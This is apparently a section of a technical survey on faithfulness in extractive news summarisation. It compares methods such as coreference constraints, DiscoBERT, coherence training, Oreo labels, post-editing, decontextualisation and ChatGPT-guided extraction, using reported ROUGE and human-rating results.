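| Repair | Words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0.786 |
| Add the two sentences that explain who "he" is | 28 | 0.667 |
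| Replace "He" with "Raj Patel" | 15 | 0.759 |
| Replace "He" with "Union leader Raj Patel" | 17 | 0.839 |

Adding whole sentences doubles the length and lowers the score most. The longest replacement raises the score, because the reference also mentions the union leader. But the phrase "Union leader Raj Patel" isn't in the article, so the result is no longer a verbatim extract.

### Making a pronoun bring its antecedent

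Durrett, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2016), in *Learning-Based Single-Document Summarization with Compression and Anaphoricity Constraints*, built the repair into the selection of text. Their system gives each piece of an article a learned score and finds the set of pieces with the highest total within a word limit. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the extract includes piece $i$ and 0 if not. The rule

$$x_i\le x_k$$

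then means that piece $i$ can appear only if piece $k$ does too.

For pronouns, the system uses coreference software that gives each possible antecedent a probability. In one example, "it" refers to Kellogg, a name that appears in an earlier piece of the article. If the software gives a single antecedent a probability above 0.8, the system may replace "it" with the name whenever the extract has not already mentioned Kellogg. If the software is less certain, but the possible antecedents in the earlier piece have a combined probability of at least 0.6, the extract must include that piece. Including the earlier piece is safer than replacing the pronoun, because a reader can often identify the right antecedent from it even if the software could not.

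Durrett and colleagues tested the system on 3,452 New York Times articles. No extract could have more words than the reference, so any added context took space from other content. Crowd workers rated the extracts' clarity and grammar on a ten-point scale and counted unclear pronouns.

| System | ROUGE-1 recall | Clarity | Unclear pronouns per extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences | 28.6 | 8.21 | 0.28 |
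| Whole sentences | 38.8 | 7.93 | 0.32 |
| Discourse units, no rules | 41.9 | 6.38 | 0.65 |
| Parts of sentences, grammar rules only | 42.5 | 7.46 | 0.44 |
| Parts of sentences, grammar and pronoun rules | 42.2 | 7.52 | 0.36 |

The pronoun rules reduced unclear pronouns by 18 per cent and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.3 points. Workers reported 0.28 unclear pronouns on average even in the openings, which should have few, so some of these reports probably reflect careless or strict reading. The rules removed about half of the reported unclear pronouns above that level.

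These figures are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the workers never saw the articles. They would have found nothing unclear in the extract that seems to attribute Patel's remark to the mayor, and they could not have noticed if the software had inserted the wrong name. When Durrett and colleagues switched off their system's pronoun rules, about 60 per cent of its extracts had a pronoun without its antecedent. Workers reported an average of only 0.44 unclear pronouns in such extracts, so they apparently found many of these pronouns clear. They may have understood the pronouns correctly, or connected them to the wrong person.

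The same rules could produce a constrained oracle, the extract with the highest ROUGE score among those that keep their antecedents. Comparing its score with the unconstrained oracle's would show how much overlap an extract must give up to keep its antecedents. Durrett and colleagues use such an oracle as their system's training target but don't report its score.

### Why discourse structure did not protect the discourse-unit oracle

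The discourse-unit oracle had the most errors in the annotation study. This is surprising because the oracle comes from work on DiscoBERT, a system Xu and colleagues designed to use both discourse structure and coreference.

DiscoBERT divides an article into discourse units (about 67 in an average CNN/Daily Mail article) and connects them in two graphs. The first uses Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes a text as a tree in which peripheral units depend on central ones. The second links any two units that mention the same person or thing. A neural network passes information along these links, so the score of a unit containing "he" can depend on the unit that names him.

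The graphs improved the trained system's ROUGE-2 only slightly, from 20.44 to 20.85. More importantly, the coreference graph affects scores but does not restrict selection. DiscoBERT can score both units highly, but it can also select the one with "he" and leave out the one with the name. The oracle does not use the coreference graph. It searches for the highest ROUGE-1 F1 and adds only those units that the first graph marks as necessary.

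This rule requires a peripheral unit to appear with the central unit it depends on, but it still lets the central unit appear alone. If the software that works out these dependencies treats "Early news reports said" as peripheral to the claim about the quintuplets, the oracle can drop the attribution and keep the claim. Xu and colleagues also traced many faults in DiscoBERT's output to mistakes by this software.

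Crowd workers rated the coherence of DiscoBERT's extracts of 200 articles at 3.15 out of 5, slightly below the 3.30 for a system that selects whole sentences. The obvious remedy is to add the pronoun rules of Durrett and colleagues to the search for a discourse-unit oracle. This would address missing antecedents but not lost attributions.

### Training a system to keep neighbouring sentences together

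A less strict approach rewards extracts whose sentences were already next to each other in the article. In *Enhancing Coherence of Extractive Summarization with Multitask Learning*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained a network on articles with shuffled sentences to recognise which sentences still followed their original neighbour. They then trained BertSum, an extractive system based on the language model BERT, to select sentences that this network scored as coherent.

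To measure the result, they calculated the percentage of an extract's sentences that directly follow the extract's previous sentence in the article, counting the article's first sentence as following its start. Lead-3 scores 100 per cent. The table gives their results on CNN/Daily Mail, with the ROUGE-2 score that Xu and colleagues report for Lead-3.

| System | Consecutive sentences | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
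| BertSum | 46.1% | 19.3 |
| With coherence training, version chosen mainly for overlap | 63.3% | 19.1 |
| With coherence training, standard version | 72.8% | 18.4 |
| With coherence training, different sampling method | 82.4% | 18.0 |
| Lead-3 | 100% | 17.6 |

At first, the share of consecutive sentences rose by 17 percentage points while the ROUGE score fell by only 0.2 points. Further increases came with larger losses, and the ROUGE score approached that of Lead-3. The standard version also took more of its sentences from the beginning of the article, as Lead-3 does.

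In the simple model used earlier to explain Lead-3, a link can break wherever an extract includes a sentence but leaves out the one before it in the article. A three-sentence BertSum extract has about 1.6 such places on average, and the standard coherence-trained version has about 0.8, so the expected number of broken links would fall by half.

Human ratings showed a much smaller benefit. Jie and colleagues had crowd workers rate extracts for 1,000 sampled entries on a scale of 1 to 5. On CNN/Daily Mail, consistency with the article rose from 3.32 to 3.38, which they report as significant, but coherence went from 3.29 to 3.28. They suggest that consistency improved because fewer pronouns ended up with the wrong antecedent. This is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it because the workers did not mark individual errors. Oddly, training for coherence did not improve the coherence ratings,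 so the scale may have been too crude to detect broken references.

### Choosing among near-equal oracles

An ordinary oracle search returns one extract, even if others match the reference equally well. Hirao and colleagues devised an algorithm that lists all of them. It builds extracts one sentence at a time and calculates an upper limit on the score each could reach with more sentences. If this limit is below the best score found so far, the algorithm stops extending that extract.

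They ran it on collections in which each summary covers several news articles. Over 80 per cent of the human-written summaries had more than one oracle, and in the 2004 collection the median number of oracles was eight. When two oracles matched the same reference, on average only about half of the sentences that appeared in either one appeared in both.

Exact ties are probably less common on CNN/Daily Mail, where each summary covers a single article. Several articles about one event repeat the same facts, so their sentences are more interchangeable. Hirao and colleagues also used recall, which gives two extracts the same score if they have the same number of matches and both fit the length limit. With F1, the extracts also have to be the same length to tie. But extracts only need to have close scores for there to be a choice between them.

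Xu and Lapata use near-ties to produce better training labels. Their method, Oreo, finds high-scoring extracts by beam search and, on CNN/Daily Mail, keeps the top 16. It then gives sentence $i$ the label

$$\ell_i=\sum_{S}p(S)\,\mathrm{ROUGE}(S)\,m_i(S),$$

where $p(S)$ is the weight of extract $S$, here the same for all 16, and $m_i(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains the sentence and 0 if not. A final step rescales the labels to run from 0 to 1. A sentence gets a high label if it appears in many of the best extracts.

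In the Jasmine Coleman article, sentences 2 (1.00), 4 (0.78) and 1 (0.57) have the three highest labels. Together they give her name, the hour, the older man, the good outcome and Croydon, so an extract made of them is faithful and fairly complete.

Training BertSum on these labels raised its ROUGE-2 on CNN/Daily Mail from 20.16 to 20.43, so averaging did not reduce the trained system's overlap with reference summaries. But Oreo does not check whether an extract misleads, and its labels cannot show that one sentence depends on another. If half of the top extracts contain a sentence with "he" and the other half contain the sentence that names him, both sentences get high labels even though no extract contained both. Xu and Lapata mention that future labels could include faithfulness.

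A faithfulness test could instead choose between complete extracts. Let $F(S)$ be a faithfulness score and $\varepsilon$ the share of the best ROUGE score that a researcher is willing to lose. The chosen extract is then

$$S^*=\underset{S}{\arg\max}\ F(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{ROUGE}(S)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{ROUGE}_{\max}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, the test only breaks exact ties. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, it can lower the score by at most 5 per cent. That would not be enough in the mayor's article, where the only extract that includes the insult and makes clear who said it scores 15 per cent below the oracle. A normal news article has thousands of possible sentence combinations, so it is more likely to have a faithful extract that scores close to the oracle.

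The computing time needed to check candidate extracts for errors would be manageable. Zhang and colleagues report that ExtEval, their error detector for extracts, takes 0.43 seconds per summary on one graphics processor. At that speed, checking 16 candidates would take about seven seconds per article, or around 23 days for all of CNN/Daily Mail's training articles. A greater difficulty is that ExtEval misses at least half of the wrong antecedents, so a search through many candidates could favour extracts whose errors it misses.

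Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of tie-break. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) comes closest, but it selects among abstractive summaries. These came from several systems trained to copy from the source to different degrees, and people judged which summaries were faithful. Choosing the most faithful and least copied summary for each text gave about 98 per cent faithful summaries, with less copying than the baseline system. Because human judgements guided the choice, this is what a perfect checker could achieve, but it does show that a faithful candidate is often available if a system produces several.

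### Editing the extract afterwards

An extract can also be edited after its sentences are selected. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program that fixes incorrect coreference by replacing the problem expression with the article's first mention of the right person or thing. Of ExtEval's 32 warnings, 28 were real errors, and the program fixed 16 of those correctly.

In practice, the program would also edit the four false alarms, so only half of its 32 edits would be correct. The 16 repairs cover at most about a quarter of the 60 incorrect coreferences that annotators marked, and less than 3 per cent of all error marks. The program uses the same coreference software to find errors and choose replacements, so one mistake by the software can spoil both steps. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the edits affected ROUGE or length, but replacing one expression should change either very little.

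In *Post-Editing Extractive Summaries by Definiteness Prediction*, Kabbara and Cheung (2021) edit extracts by changing only "the", "a" and "an". In their example, a student sends a suspicious package to a school. The extract omits the sentence that introduces the student, then reports that police questioned "the student" for five hours. Their program changes this to "a student", so readers no longer look for an earlier mention.

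Three native English speakers compared original and edited extracts, 100 for each combination of system and dataset, without knowing which was which. On average, they preferred the edited version about three times as often as the original. Kabbara and Cheung did not measure ROUGE because changing articles such as "a" and "the" would barely affect it. The length also stays almost the same, so this repair gives up the least content of all.

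However, the judges compared the texts on coherence, readability or fluency, not faithfulness. "A student" reads better, but the reader still doesn't learn that this student sent the package. The edit can also create an error if the extract includes the antecedent. In the Everest article, "the 34-member team" is the Indian army group. If an extract includes the sentence about that group, changing the phrase to "a 34-member team" would suggest a second expedition.

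The program could well make such mistakes. On news, its choices matched human annotators' at most 82 per cent of the time, although the annotators did not always agree with each other. Kabbara and Cheung also found signs that the program relied on the writing style of its training texts instead of working out what the reader already knew.

### Rewriting each sentence to stand alone

Editing can go further and make every sentence understandable without the article. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined this task in *Decontextualization* as rewriting a sentence, given its context, so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. They collected examples from Wikipedia and trained models to do the task. *DnDScore* (2024) describes the four kinds of edit in their scheme. The table applies these edits to extracts discussed earlier.

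| Edit | Extracted text | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or complete a name | "He called the pay offer an insult" | "Raj Patel called the pay offer an insult" |
| Remove a linking term | "But they do leave their trash" | "They do leave their trash" |
| Add the scope of a claim | "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets" | "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets born in the U.S." |
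| Add background | "Raj Patel called the pay offer an insult" | "Raj Patel, the union's leader, called the pay offer an insult" |

Some sentences need more than one edit. Removing "but" from the Everest sentence still leaves "they" unexplained. The last two edits also make the text longer, so a system has to balance clarity against length. *DnDScore* cites research on this balance in biographies, where several people may share a name and the rewrite should add only enough detail to identify the right one.

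Not every sentence can be repaired this way. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) uses a model that first classifies a rewrite as feasible, infeasible or unnecessary, and leaves the sentence unchanged in the last two cases. That is reasonable when the sentence is already clear, but when a rewrite is infeasible, an extract would keep the sentence's errors. A summariser could leave such sentences out, but the summary would lose some content.

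*Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) uses a language model to decontextualise sentences without training it on examples. The model receives the sentence, its ambiguous discourse units and other units that could explain them, chosen by their discourse relation to the ambiguous ones. It must stay as close as possible to the original wording. The paper considers attribution, the relation between a claim and its source, unlikely to make a sentence clearer, and warns that evaluation may penalise adding it.

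This is a serious omission for faithful extracts. Adding "Early news reports said" to the claim about the Busby girls matters more than adding "born in the U.S.", because with only the location added, the sentence would be clear on its own but still false according to the article.

Rewriting also cannot correct a misleading selection. In the invented story about the arrested coach, readers of the Lead-3 extract would not learn of his release even if every sentence named him in full.

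Rewritten extracts are no longer guaranteed to be verbatim. A model that replaces "he" with a name can choose the wrong name, which is the kind of error extraction was supposed to prevent. A system could limit this risk by putting its additions in square brackets, as journalists do in quotations, so that readers can see which words come from the source. Even marked changes may be unacceptable in legal text, where Rittikar and Ramanna wanted readers to be able to trace each provision. For such text, adding the preceding paragraph to the extract would be safer.

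### What language models change

A language model can read the whole article before choosing sentences, so in principle it could detect when one sentence depends on another. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* tested an early version of ChatGPT in 2023. On CNN/Daily Mail, its extracts had a ROUGE-1 of 39.25, against 44.41 for MatchSumm, the trained system. Showing it three examples raised the score to 42.38. Another language model rated ChatGPT's extracts almost as highly as MatchSumm's (3.24 against 3.28).

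The study did not test whether the extracts misled readers. Its faithfulness figures come from a different procedure, in which ChatGPT selected sentences and then wrote a new summary guided by them. The table shows this procedure's results on CNN/Daily Mail, including those for a version guided by oracle extracts.

| What ChatGPT used to write the summary | ROUGE-L | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
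| The article only | 28.39 | 6.35 | 45.32 |
| The article and its own extract | 29.16 | 51.65 | 51.72 |
| The article and an oracle extract | 33.32 | 53.67 | 52.46 |

Both automatic faithfulness scores rose without any loss of overlap. Oracle extracts guided ChatGPT about as well as its own extracts did, despite the errors that oracles tend to contain. This may be because ChatGPT still had the full article, which identified who "he" was. But FactCC favours copied sentences, so its large increase may be partly due to more copying in the guided summaries. As with decontextualisation, the final text is no longer verbatim.

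If a language model has to quote its source, software can check that each quotation appears there word for word. This catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. In the annotation study, the systems other than the discourse-unit oracle produced 1,500 summaries made entirely of whole sentences from the articles. All of them would pass this check, but annotators marked 474 errors in them.
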